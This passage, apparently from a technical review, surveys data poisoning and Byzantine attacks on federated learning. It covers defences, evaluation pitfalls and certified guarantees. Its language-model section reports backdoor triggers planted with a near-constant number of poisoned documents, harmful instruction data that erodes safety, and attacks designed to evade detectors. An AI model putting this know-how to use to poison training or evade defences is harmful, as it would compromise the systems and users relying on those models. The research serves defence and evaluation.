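| Marked some images and relabelled them | Data | 69.7% | 74.2% |

Crude manipulation of updates lowered accuracy by 17 to 21 points on average, even though the servers used defences. Poisoned data lowered it by less than 2 points, but the marked images planted a backdoor, an error that the attacker can trigger later by putting the same mark on any image. The trigger worked about three times in four, and measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the backdoor.

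Zhang and colleagues also varied the corrupted fraction on MNIST, with 5, 10 or 24 bad clients out of 50. From 5 to 24 bad clients, accuracy fell by about 15% when they sent random noise and by 35% when they reversed their updates. When they planted a backdoor by poisoning data with marked images, accuracy hardly changed, but the backdoor worked more often.

FLTrust and DnC stayed within about 1% of their earlier accuracy against manipulated updates, even with 24 bad clients out of 50, while Krum lost about 35% over the same range. That share of bad clients, 48%, is still below the limit of one half. FLTrust gets its advantage from a small trusted dataset, which few other rules have. The server uses this data to compute its own update and compares each client's update with it. DnC needs no extra data and discards the updates that stand out most along the direction in which the updates vary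 most.

The best defence against manipulated updates can be weak against attacks on chosen inputs. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust had the highest average accuracy against manipulated updates, at 72.0%, compared with 57.2% for plain averaging. But attacks on chosen inputs, most of which combined poisoned data with manipulated updates, succeeded 46% of the time against FLTrust and 9% of the time against Multi-Krum. Skewed data also weakened defences. Against manipulated updates on MNIST, with one gradient step per round, DnC's average accuracy fell from 95.1% on evenly divided data to 66.1% on skewed data.

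Shejwalkar and colleagues are more optimistic about small federations. They consider manipulated updates unlikely among banks or hospitals because these organisations have contracts with one another and professionally maintained software. They also found that poisoned data had no effect on plain averaging with 50 organisations. But in that test, the attackers were a small share of the customers or patients who supply the data. Even when they all belonged to the same few organisations, the other organisations outweighed those few.

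That result does not cover the case where one of ten clients has all its data mislabelled. In the digit tests by Peng, Li and colleagues, such a client lowered plain averaging's score by almost 10 points when the data were most skewed.

### Damage to a single class

An attacker may only want the model to misclassify one class. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) tested this on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. They had between 2% and 50% of the clients poison only their data, by relabeling one class as another. Recall of the attacked class fell by about 10% when 4% of clients were malicious, and by about 20% when 10% were.

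Overall accuracy barely reflects this damage. If the attacked class makes up a tenth of the test images, a 20% loss of recall lowers accuracy by at most 2 points. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured about the same drop for general poisoning at 0.1% of clients, and they would have called this result robust. But the same drop would be unacceptable in a medical model if it meant missing a fifth of the tumours the model used to find.

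*Federated Art Chase* (2026) found a much higher threshold in a small federation that classified drawings, where bad clients relabelled circles as donuts. The damage depended on the share of the training circles these clients held rather than on the number of bad clients. At 10% bad clients, the single bad client held only 31 of the 1,381 circles, or about 2%. The attack had little effect unless most of the circles were mislabelled. In one run, the model stopped recognising 97.8% of the circles. Circles made up a tenth of the test set, so this alone should lower accuracy by 9.8 points. The measured drop was 9.7 points, so the other classes were almost unaffected.

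This fits the limit of one half for errors that all go to the same wrong class. But Tolpegin and colleagues found losses at 4% and 10%, so a model can get worse well before that point. Task difficulty may explain the difference. Without an attack, the drawing model was almost 98% accurate, so it probably separated most circles from donuts by a wide margin. In CIFAR-10, many images lie close to the boundary between two classes, and a few wrong labels could change how the model classifies them.

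The share of clients is the wrong number to report for attacks that mislabel data. A hospital that supplies 60% of a federation's images of a rare disease can make most of the labels for that disease wrong by itself. If every hospital supplied the same number of these images, more than half of the hospitals would have to mislabel all of theirs to have the same effect.

Defences that look for unusually large updates may miss these attacks, because the poisoned updates can be of ordinary size, as *AntiFLipper* (2025) points out. That paper studies label flipping by up to 40% of clients. Its method compares the accuracy each client reports with the accuracy expected from that client's mix of classes. For example, a client that has many cat images and has relabelled them will report a lower accuracy than expected. The method depends on clients reporting their accuracy truthfully. A client may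 do so if the attacker controls only its data, but a Byzantine client can report a false accuracy.

### Backdoors under realistic conditions

Backdoors are harder to detect than general damage, but less reliable than many experiments suggest. Chen and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks on images, text and tables, with plain averaging and no defence. Between 1% and 10% of the 100 clients were corrupted, and the server drew ten clients at random in each round. Most of these attacks combine poisoned data with changes to how the corrupted clients train or send their updates, so the results do not apply to poisoned data alone.

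When all clients had similar data, equally fast devices and reliable connections, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets. Under more realistic conditions, one attack still worked consistently on Texas100, a set of hospital records, but three others had little success whatever fraction of clients was corrupted. On CIFAR-10 and two text datasets, several attacks remained highly effective under these conditions. Chen and colleagues changed the data, the devices and the connections together, so the comparison cannot show which of these changes weakened the attacks.

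More corrupted clients did not always make a backdoor more effective. On the Purchase data, one attack worked well at one corrupted fraction and worse at others, but accuracy on ordinary inputs collapsed at that fraction, which an operator would have noticed. For this reason, Chen and colleagues average an attack's success over the last tenth of the rounds and report how much it fluctuates, together with the accuracy on ordinary inputs.

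Their paper contains no results for attacks on overall accuracy, so its conclusion that idealised tests overstate the risk is based only on backdoor attacks. Even the lowest fraction of corrupted clients in the paper, 1%, is ten times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for poisoned data on phones, and a hundred times their figure for manipulated updates.

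## Do the same fractions hold for language models?

The tolerated fractions reported so far come mostly from image classifiers, with a few from text tasks such as AGNews, and they do not hold for language models. When a fifth of the clients held harmful instruction data, fine-tuned models lost most of their safe responses to harmful requests but stayed about as useful as before. Hidden triggers can be planted with so few documents that their share of the training text poorly predicts the danger. Ordinary language ability, however, declines as the share of bad text grows.

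### A fifth of the clients is enough

Pretraining on a huge amount of text gives a language model a general command of language. Instruction tuning then trains it to answer requests, using far fewer examples. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, simulated this second stage with ten clients and the seven-billion-parameter model Llama2-7B. Each client held 500 examples, and the server drew three clients in each of 100 rounds. Seven clients had ordinary conversations from one of two public collections, LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. The other three had harmful requests with answers that complied, but otherwise followed the training procedure, so they were data poisoners rather than Byzantine clients.

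The researchers then gave the finished model a set of harmful requests, and MD-Judge, a language model, classified each response as safe or unsafe. With LMSYS-Chat as the honest data, 66.2% of responses were safe without an attack. With three malicious clients, 26.0% or 11.4% were safe, depending on the source of the harmful data. The model's usefulness hardly changed. On the first questions of MT-Bench, a general test graded from 1 to 10, it scored 4.19 without the attack and 4.14 or 4.19 with it.

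*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) repeated this design with the newer Llama3.1-8B and varied the share of malicious clients. The table shows the results for one source of harmful data.

| Malicious clients | Safe responses, LMSYS-Chat | Usefulness, LMSYS-Chat | Safe responses, WildChat | Usefulness, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.8% | 2.72 | 53.9% | 4.17 |
| 20% | 20.8% | 3.18 | 10.6% | 3.78 |
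| 30% | 14.8% | 3.18 | 7.9% | 3.95 |
| 40% | 7.3% | 3.28 | 6.5% | 4.01 |
| 50% | 7.7% | 3.34 | 5.0% | 3.88 |

Most of the damage had already occurred at 20%, the lowest share tested, so safety must start to fall at a lower share. The usefulness scores show no comparable decline. Two runs on LMSYS-Chat without malicious clients scored 2.72 and 2.90, so differences of 0.2 mean little.

The size of the loss also depends on which safety score is used. Tao and colleagues also used a simple text-matching test, which rated 90.8% of responses as safe without an attack and 60.8% with 20% malicious clients. An operator who required half of responses to be safe would accept the attacked model under this test but reject it under MD-Judge.

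A likely reason for the low tolerance is that ordinary conversations contain few harmful requests. Suppose 3% of each honest client's 500 examples are refusals of such requests. Eight honest clients then hold 120 refusals, while two malicious clients hold 1,000 harmful answers. The malicious clients make up 20% of the total but supply 89% of the examples that show how to respond to a harmful request.

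Malicious clients can also make a model refuse too often. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes a federation in which some clients trained the model to refuse requests on a chosen topic. The model refused these requests more often as the share of malicious clients grew. When 20% of clients were malicious, the model's general helpfulness and safety also tended to fall, which the paper attributes to the smaller share of ordinary instructions and safety examples.

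### Robust aggregation barely helped

Ye and colleagues tested six robust rules, including the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and DnC, on four combinations of honest and harmful data. In these 24 tests, the largest gain over federated averaging was 5.4 percentage points in the share of responses that MD-Judge classified as safe. Tao and colleagues tested seven rules with 30% malicious clients, and their largest gain was 5.8 points.

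Ye and colleagues attribute this to the similar training goals of honest and malicious clients. Both train the model to answer requests directly and in detail, but the malicious clients' requests are harmful. When the researchers compared the updates of ten clients with five kinds of data, the malicious clients did not form a visible group. Krum gave no weight to two of the honest clients.

Drawing clients at random makes the task even harder. With three malicious clients among ten and three drawn per round, attackers make up most of the drawn clients in about 18 of the 100 rounds, and a rule that follows the majority then favours them. The experiments do not show how much of the failure comes from these rounds.

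The server can detect malicious clients if examples of malicious updates are available in advance. Tao and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on labelled examples of honest and malicious updates, and the server used it to give suspicious clients less weight. In the strongest version, each client also trained a separate copy of the adjustable parameters from a fixed starting point, only for this check. With LMSYS-Chat, this version kept 77.1% of responses safe when 30% of clients were malicious and 75.4% when half were, about the same as without an attack.

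This success depends on a lot of prior knowledge. The classifier's training examples came from the same datasets as the clients' data, though the researchers excluded overlapping examples. The clients also had to start from the same random parameters as the classifier's training runs. A classifier for one language model may work poorly for another, and the result does not show that the server could recognise an unfamiliar kind of harmful data.

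Ye and colleagues instead repaired the model after federated training. The server trained it for another 500 steps on 1,000 safe examples, which another language model had helped to generate. Safe responses rose from 26.0% to 84.2%, while usefulness stayed at about 4.2. The repaired model was safer than the unattacked one, which gave 66.2% safe responses but had received no extra safety training. The gain therefore reflects both the repair and the ordinary benefit of more safety data.

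Robust rules can do better when an attack damages general language ability. *FedLNS* (2026) measures this damage by perplexity, which is the number of equally likely next tokens (words or parts of words) that would leave a model equally uncertain. As the share of malicious clients rose from 0% to 40%, perplexity rose by 28% with federated averaging, 18% with the median and 17% with Multi-Krum. The trimmed mean and norm-bounding did worse than federated averaging, with increases of 36% and 48%. The paper's own method limited the increase to 3%, but its perplexity was about 1,250 even without malicious clients. A model with perplexity that high has learned very little, so these percentages may not apply to a capable one.

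### Poor answers and doubtful preferences

There is much less evidence about accidental errors. *FedDQC* (2024) considers clients whose instruction data vary in quality. Each client scores how well its answers match their instructions, and training starts with the best matches and ends with the worst. The paper reports that this order improves the final model when good and bad examples are mixed. This supports one remedy but does not establish what share of poor answers ordinary federated averaging could tolerate.

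Another common kind of training data records which of two answers a person preferred, and these labels can also be wrong. In centralised training, *RLTHF* (2025) used a model to find doubtful labels in two widely used datasets. The model's choice differed from the label for 25% of HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations, and 20% of TL;DR, a collection of summaries. Reversing these labels before training improved results on both datasets, which suggests that most of them were wrong. The percentages are still a model's estimates rather than checked error rates. No published study appears to have measured how such errors affect federated fine-tuning.

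### 250 documents among billions of tokens

A percentage may be the wrong unit for measuring how much poisoned data it takes to plant a hidden trigger. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested this in the largest experiment of its kind at the time, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

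The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. With 250 documents, this worked at every model size and for every amount of clean text, but with 100 it did not. The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger, and in the successful runs the final rise was more than 200.

The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. Their share of a training set with $D$ tokens is

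$$p=\frac{420{,}000}{D}.$$

Corrupted tokens make up 0.007% of the smallest training set, which has 6 billion tokens, or about one token in 14,000. In the largest, which has 260 billion, they make up 0.00016%, or about one in 620,000. A threshold calculated as a fraction of the smallest training set would therefore be more than 40 times too high for the largest.

The same pattern appeared in two further tests. Souly and colleagues continued the pretraining of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a trigger that switched its language from English to German. Between 0.1% and 5% of the data were bad, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many bad examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a trigger that made it comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

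This is consistent with the earlier argument about majorities. A wrong label on a cat competes with correct labels on similar cats, so the share of wrong labels matters. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it provides almost no competing examples. Nearly all training texts that contain the trigger are corrupted, however much other text the model is trained on.

The number of bad examples needed varies with the training conditions. The model needed more when many of them entered the same training step, perhaps because the number of separate steps matters. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened the language switch. All the models were trained centrally, and the triggers produced simple behaviours. More complex behaviours may need more examples.

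Souly and colleagues did not test whether a trigger from pretraining survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) provides some evidence that it can, using a model with 4 billion parameters pretrained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. The attack succeeded on a test if the unwanted behaviour appeared at least once in 32 attempts. The success rate was 0.2% after pretraining, 22.5% after instruction tuning and 20.0% after the final stage, so a check straight after pretraining would have missed nearly all of the effect. However, the result comes from a single run with about 100 million poisoned tokens, over 200 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

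### Clean data can strengthen a trigger

Even the number of bad examples does not alone determine the outcome. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples that carried a hidden tendency to answer in German, triggered by a user's name. After training on these examples alone, the model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same task, it answered in German 72% of the time if the name appeared, and never in the control tests with other names or no name.

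Another experiment kept the total at 30,000 examples and varied the share that were bad. The model gave no German answers when the examples were all clean or all bad. The rate of German answers peaked at 58.7%, when 30% of the examples were bad. A degradation curve for this effect would therefore rise and then fall, and a test at 100% corruption would make the data look harmless.

Clarke and colleagues propose that the clean examples supply a contrast. If every example of a task contains the trigger, the training data gives no evidence that the trigger matters. Clean examples without the trigger show that the task alone should not produce the unwanted behaviour. A small image classifier showed the same effect. After training with 500 mislabelled digits that carried a mark, it made the intended error on 9.8% of marked test digits from other classes. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled, unmarked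 digits raised this to 60.5%.

In a federation, honest clients could unintentionally provide this contrast, and a client that examined only its own data could miss the danger. But federated averaging reduces a malicious client's weight as more honest clients join, which central training does not do, so the constant number may not hold in federated training.

The experiments by Ye and colleagues and by Tao and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the number of malicious clients from the effect of their share. Ye and colleagues kept the share at 30% and increased the total to 50 and 100 clients, where 11.4% and 9.4% of responses were safe, respectively. Tao and colleagues always used ten clients, so the number and the share of malicious clients rose together. A direct test would keep the number of malicious clients fixed and add honest ones.

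### Ordinary ability falls with the share of bad text

General language ability behaves differently. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, trained small language models on 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens. They corrupted between 0% and 50% of the text samples by replacing half of the tokens in each with random ones. From the results, they fitted a formula for the loss on held-out text. If $Q$ is the share of intact samples, corruption increases the loss by

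$$\Delta L=B\,D^{-\beta}\left(Q^{-\gamma}-1\right),$$

with $B\approx1{,}442$, $\beta\approx0.396$ and $\gamma\approx0.401$. Perplexity is $e^L$, so it grows by a factor of $e^{\Delta L}$. The table gives the increases that the formula implies.

| Corrupted samples | 100 million tokens | 1 billion tokens | 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.3% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 16% | 6.2% | 2.5% |
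| 50% | 37% | 13% | 5.2% |

The damage grows with the corrupted share, and more text reduces it. The formula also shows how much clean text would give the same loss:

$$D_{\text{clean}}=D\,Q^{\gamma/\beta}.$$

Since $\gamma/\beta\approx1.01$, corrupting half of the samples with random words has almost the same effect as removing them. In a separate translation test, the exponent was about 0.69, so a half-corrupted dataset was about as useful as a clean one 62% of its size. Subramanyam and colleagues conclude that the amount of usable data falls more slowly than quality in both tasks, but their formula supports this only for translation.

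Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, also found a steady decline in models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They mixed either gibberish or unexpected French answers into the training text and measured perplexity on ordinary text. The relative increase approximately followed

$$\Delta(\varepsilon)\approx C\,\varepsilon^a,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of bad tokens. If $a$ were 1, doubling the bad share would double the damage, and if $a$ were 2, it would quadruple it. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and during training. At the end of the planned training, both $C$ and $a$ were higher for larger models. Larger models are then more sensitive at high bad shares, but their disadvantage shrinks as the share gets smaller.

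These results are compatible with the constant number of documents. A share of 0.00016% is far too small to noticeably change ordinary perplexity, but it can still train a model to respond to a phrase that appears nowhere else.

### Pretraining across many sites

Pretraining no longer has to take place in one data centre. *Agora* (2026) describes a run where 330 contributed machines trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes another run, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model. Participants could join both runs without prior approval.

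In *Agora*'s design, different machines hold different parts of the model and pass intermediate results to one another. A bad participant could therefore disrupt the calculation itself, and theorems about averaging complete updates do not cover this. *Go With The Flow* (2025) studies a similar design and considers machines that drop out, but not Byzantine ones. It calls work on training language models with Byzantine participants "non-existent". No published study appears to have measured what fraction of corrupted participants this kind of pretraining can tolerate.

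## When is measured robustness only apparent?

A robustness test covers only the task, data split, corruption and score that the tester chose, so a good result may reflect easy choices. Robustness is more likely to be real if it holds on a harder task, with data that differs more between clients, under corruption tailored to the method, and when the score is broken down by class and client. Almost all published tests leave out at least one of these checks.

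### Six common faults

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences against poisoning and identified six faults in how researchers test them.

| Fault | Share of papers | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only on MNIST, an easy dataset | about 30% | Defence looks too strong |
| Similar data at every client | about 50% | Defence looks too strong |
| Simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels | about 40% | Defence looks too strong |
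| No results for individual clients | 96% | Average hides damage |
| No test with a large population such as phones | 76% | Attack may look too strong |
| Slow training algorithm | about 40% | System looks too fragile |

They then re-tested three defences: the trimmed mean; FLDetector, which removes clients whose updates differ from a forecast based on their earlier ones; and FedRecover, which tries to repair a model after an attack. In most of these tests, 20% of the clients sent manipulated updates, so the losses don't show how much harm the same share of clients with merely bad data would cause.

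### Harder tasks and more varied data

With the trimmed mean, the attack lowered accuracy by less than one point on MNIST but by up to 50 points on CIFAR-10. Testing only on MNIST would not have shown whether the trimmed mean had stopped the attack or the task was too easy for the attack to matter.

FLDetector showed the same pattern. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it found every malicious client and flagged no honest ones, even after the researchers slightly altered the images or labels. On FEMNIST, where each client holds one person's handwriting, it found no malicious clients. Honest updates differ more from one another there, so a manipulated update is harder to distinguish from them.

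Measured robustness also depends on how researchers divide the data among clients. Khan and colleagues compared the Dirichlet split with another common method, which sorts clients into groups and gives each group extra examples of one class. Clients within a group then have similar data, and all clients have about the same number of examples. The table shows the trimmed mean's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST.

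| Split | No attack | Under attack | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups, mild skew | 89% | 84% | 5 |
| Groups, strong skew | 84% | 75% | 9 |
| Dirichlet 0.5 | 88% | 80% | 8 |
| Dirichlet 0.1 | 86% | 59% | 27 |

Both methods produce heterogeneous data, but at the strongest skew the attack did three times as much damage under the Dirichlet split as under the other. Without an attack, the two splits differed by only 2 points, so the weakness would not have shown up in a clean run.

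### Attacks chosen with the defence in mind

The attack in that table pushes every parameter against the direction of the honest average. A stronger attack searches for the largest push that the aggregation rule still accepts, and it lowered accuracy at Dirichlet 0.1 from 59% to 51%.

The choice of attack can matter far more than this. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences on CIFAR-10 with ten honest and four Byzantine clients in each round. The Min-Max attack sends a harmful update whose distance from any honest update is at most the largest distance between two honest updates. Min-Sum similarly limits the sum of squared distances, while ALIE shifts each parameter slightly, staying within the honest clients' normal range.

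| Attack | Trimmed mean | Krum | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 79.5% | 60.2% | 81.3% |
| Reversed updates | 59.7% | 44.7% | 81.3% |
| ALIE | 39.3% | 22.2% | 55.1% |
| Min-Max | 13.4% | 61.6% | 48.8% |
| Min-Sum | 14.1% | 45.6% | 43.8% |

In a test with only random noise, the trimmed mean would look almost as good as FLTrust, but under the Min-Max attack the trimmed mean does little better than guessing. The most damaging attack is also different for each of the three rules. Sun and colleagues therefore use the lowest accuracy over seven attacks as their main score.

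Even that score can be too high if none of the attacks targets the method being tested. The researchers' own method, FUSE, compares each update with those that a small trusted dataset would produce. It kept 73.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the worst of the seven attacks, but accuracy fell to 65.6% when the researchers designed an attack to pass FUSE's checks.

Khan and colleagues designed an attack against FLDetector in which each malicious client calculates the update that the server predicts for it, then sends one that differs by no more than an ordinary prediction error. FLDetector had been perfect on MNIST, but under this attack it missed every malicious client in seven of eight settings.

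An attack can also have no effect because of the test's settings. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested aggregation rules on three medical datasets, each naturally divided among four or six hospitals or regions. With so few clients and one attacker, the standard formula for ALIE sets the shift to zero. The attacker then sends the exact average of all updates, and every defence appears to withstand the attack.

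Tests of accidental noise need the same care, as FedCorr's results with and without clean clients showed.

### Averages that hide damage

Suppose a model recognises each of ten equally common classes 90% of the time. If its accuracy on one class falls to 30% and the others stay the same, its overall accuracy is still 84%. That drop is within a 10-point margin, so it would count as tolerable, even though the model now misses most examples of one class.

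Imbalanced data make averages even less reliable. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 examples from every class except one and attacked the trimmed mean again.

| Training data | Score | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Overall accuracy | 70.8% | 42.7% |
| Imbalanced | Overall accuracy | 68% | 48% |
| Imbalanced | Average over classes | 52% | 27% |
| Imbalanced | Large class only | 86.2% | 64.3% |

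The large class dominates the overall accuracy of the model trained on imbalanced data, so the model seems more robust, with a loss of 20 points instead of 28. The figures imply that its average accuracy on the other nine classes fell from about 48% to 23%.

Results can differ just as much between clients. On FEMNIST, the attack lowered the global model's accuracy from 82% to 66%, and accuracy for most individual clients was below 66%.

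A robust rule can even leave the worst-served client worse off than plain averaging would. On heart-disease records from four hospitals, Malkani tested an attack that shifts each parameter by one standard deviation of the honest updates. On average, this was the mildest of the attacks compared. Yet it lowered the accuracy of the worst-served honest hospital by 9.5 points with the median, compared with almost no change with plain averaging.

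An attacker can also keep overall accuracy high deliberately. *Fairis* (2026) describes attacks that make a model less fair while keeping its accuracy close to normal. Rules that flag updates far from the others may miss these attacks, because distance does not measure fairness.

### Honest clients with unusual data

A rule that discards unusual updates can look robust because it removes attackers, yet also discard updates from honest clients with rare data. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) gives a short proof that this problem is partly unavoidable. Suppose seven of ten clients send 0 and three send 1. A rule that tolerates any three bad clients must return exactly 0 under the definition of the robustness coefficient, because the seven could be the only honest clients, and they all agree. If all ten are honest, the correct average is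 0.3, but the rule still ignores the three that sent 1 and returns 0.

The proof also gives the smallest possible coefficient when the rule allows for $\hat f$ bad clients but only $f\le\hat f$ are bad:

$$\kappa\ge\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}.$$

With ten honest clients and a rule configured to tolerate three bad ones, this is $3/7$, whereas plain averaging would have no error. Overestimating the number of attackers therefore increases the error even when nobody attacks.

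Sun and colleagues measured which clients a defence rejects in a form of federated learning that gives more weight to clients on which the model performs badly. This weighting makes those clients' updates larger. H-nobs, an earlier defence that filters updates by size, rejected between 22% and 36% of the updates from the fifth of honest clients with the highest loss, and up to 92% on MNIST under the least favourable attack.

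FUSE rejected at most 10% of these updates on average, but it too needs a limit on how many clients to reject. In one MNIST run, the researchers left this limit at four while reducing the actual number of attackers from four to zero. In the worst case, the high-loss clients kept only 61% of their intended influence, down from 84%. Global accuracy hardly changed, so measuring it alone would have missed this loss.

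Mislabelled data cause a similar conflict, because clients with wrong labels and clients with rare data both have high losses. In *FedPCA*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025) divided skin images among 20 clients. A fifth of the clients had grainy images, which stood in for rare data, and a tenth had labels that were all wrong. The researchers took a method that favours high-loss clients and replaced its averaging step with the median. Average accuracy over ordinary and grainy test images fell only from 54.8% to 54.1%, but accuracy on whichever type the model classified less accurately fell from 43.4% to 38.7%.

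If the average weights both kinds of image equally, accuracy on the better-served kind rose by about 3 points, which almost offset the loss in the average. The scores varied by several points between runs, so this result alone is weak evidence. On brain scans, however, the median also lowered the worst score more than the average at all three noise settings, by 1 to 2 points.

Large clients can also lose influence. In Malkani's skin-image test, the median gave the largest of six centres about half the influence it would have had under equal treatment, because its updates differed most from the others. Accuracy can rise even when a client loses influence. In the heart-disease test, the median halved the smallest hospital's influence, but the average score and the worst hospital's score were both higher than with equally weighted averaging.

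### Two runs that show what a method adds

Two comparison runs isolate a method's contribution. One uses the same corrupted data without the method, and the other uses only the clean clients.

Suppose federated averaging scores 70% when trained on all clients and 80% when trained on only the clean ones, and a special method trained on all clients also scores 80%. The method has recovered the 10 points lost to the bad clients, but their data have added nothing. If training on the clean clients alone had scored 76%, the method would have learned something useful from the bad clients' data. Removing the bad clients would have been better than using the method if the clean clients alone had scored 84%.

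Both runs need the same data split and training schedule as the method, since rankings can reverse when these change. The clean run is possible only in an experiment where the researchers know which clients are bad. If every client has some wrong labels, the equivalent is to train only on the correctly labelled examples.

Wu and colleagues ran nearly this comparison. One version of FedPCA discards all data from clients that it identifies as mislabelled. Another keeps the images from those clients for which the model makes a confident prediction, and uses that prediction as the label. The two versions had almost the same average accuracy on skin images (59.1% and 59.2%) and on brain scans. On CIFAR-10, with 60% of clients mislabelled and half of those clients' labels wrong, discarding the data scored 84.2% and reusing it scored 82.4%. The method tolerated the bad data, but reusing it brought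 no clear gain.

Khan and colleagues compared FedRecover, a repair method, with restarting training without the malicious clients. On one task, when both could request the same number of full updates from clients, FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy and restarting reached about 80%.

A clean run also shows how much accuracy a federation loses merely because an attacker stops supplying honest data. Malkani removed each hospital in turn and trained on the others with the same random choices. The total loss then splits into two parts:

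$$A_{\text{attack}}-A_{\text{clean}}=(A_{\text{absent}}-A_{\text{clean}})+(A_{\text{attack}}-A_{\text{absent}}).$$

The first bracket is the effect of losing the hospital's honest data, and the second is the damage from its bad updates. The table shows both effects for skin images when the attacker is the largest of the six centres, which holds 53.4% of the training images. The scores are recall averaged over the classes, and the scores under attack are also averaged over several attacks, including flipped labels.

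| Rule | All honest | Centre absent | Centre attacks | Damage from bad updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 49.6% | 39.0% | 30.5% | 8.5 points |
| Median | 44.3% | 36.8% | 33.0% | 3.8 points |
| Centered clipping | 49.4% | 39.0% | 36.1% | 2.9 points |
| Average weighted by data | 54.8% | 38.9% | 21.3% | 17.6 points |
| Median weighted by data | 48.9% | 37.5% | 12.4% | 25.1 points |

Centered clipping limited the damage from the attack but did not remove it. It lost 13.3 points in total, 10.4 of them because of the missing data. Its score under attack was still below the 39.0% that the five honest centres reached without the attacker.

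The weighted median fails for a different reason. For each parameter, it sorts the centres' values and picks the one at which their cumulative weight reaches one half. A centre with more than half the weight therefore always determines the result, even if it is the only bad one of six. Even without an attack, the other centres had almost no influence, and one of them scored 43.1% on its own patients, compared with 74.3% under weighted averaging.

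This weakness would not appear in a test with equal-sized clients. Small federations also rule out some methods. Krum's guarantee requires at least $2f+3$ clients for $f$ attackers, so it does not cover even one attacker among four hospitals.

### Guarantees for individual predictions

Theorems about robust aggregation bound how far training can go wrong, but they don't identify which predictions will change. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) provides a guarantee for predictions by training many separate models.

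1. The server divides the clients into groups, using a fixed function of their user IDs.
2. Each group trains its own model.
3. For each test example, the models vote on the class.

A bad client can corrupt only its own group's model. In the worst case, it takes one vote from the correct class and gives it to the strongest rival, which narrows the lead by two. The correct class is therefore safe from $m$ bad clients if

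$$v_{\text{correct}}-v_{\text{rival}}\ge 2m,$$

with a small adjustment for ties. Suppose 14 of 20 models vote "cat" and four vote "dog". With four bad clients, "cat" still wins by 10 votes to 8, while five could force a tie.

Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that pass this check, and no attack by up to $m$ clients can push accuracy below it. With 1,000 clients in 500 groups, FLCert certified 81% accuracy on MNIST against 100 bad clients (10%). *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) describes an earlier version that certified 88% against 20 bad clients out of 1,000.

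Splitting clients into groups leaves each model with little data. With $N$ groups, the guarantee can cover at most $N/2$ bad clients, so tolerating more bad clients requires more and smaller groups. In the 81% result, each group had two clients on average, with about 60 images each. This may be enough for handwritten digits, but harder tasks usually need more data.

Skewed data add to the problem, since a small group may lack whole classes. Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *CARVY-FL*, tested 100 clients, each holding 50 images drawn from two digits. They used the clients' first updates to infer which clients had similar data, then formed groups that mixed clients with different data. Certified accuracy stayed above 80% for up to five bad clients, compared with two for FLCert's random groups.

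However, CARVY-FL's guarantee assumes the groups are fixed. The server forms them from the clients' updates, so a bad client might also change how the server groups the other clients, and the vote count does not account for this. FLCert avoids this problem by grouping clients by fixed IDs. Nakada and colleagues tested their method only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so it is unclear how much accuracy it could certify on a harder task.

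*CRFL* (2021) instead limits the size of the model's parameters and adds random noise to them during training. At test time, noisy copies of the model vote. According to *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023), more noise strengthens the guarantee but clearly lowers accuracy. The guarantee is also narrower than FLCert's. Cao, Zhang and colleagues point out that it covers one type of backdoor attack and only limited changes to the training data, but a real attacker can change the data freely.

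Even certified accuracy is an average over test examples, so when it is 80%, most of the unprotected examples could belong to one class or one client.

### When a system looks too fragile

Poor test conditions can also exaggerate the damage from an attack. In FedSGD, each client sends one gradient per round instead of a model trained over many steps, so learning takes more rounds. The original study of FedRecover used FedSGD on MNIST for 2,000 rounds, and an attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81%. Khan and colleagues used federated averaging instead and reached 98% in 50 rounds. The same attack lowered their accuracy to 96%, though elsewhere they report a loss of less than one point. Fewer rounds give attackers fewer chances to interfere, but Khan and colleagues also tuned the training settings, so the number of rounds may not explain the whole difference.

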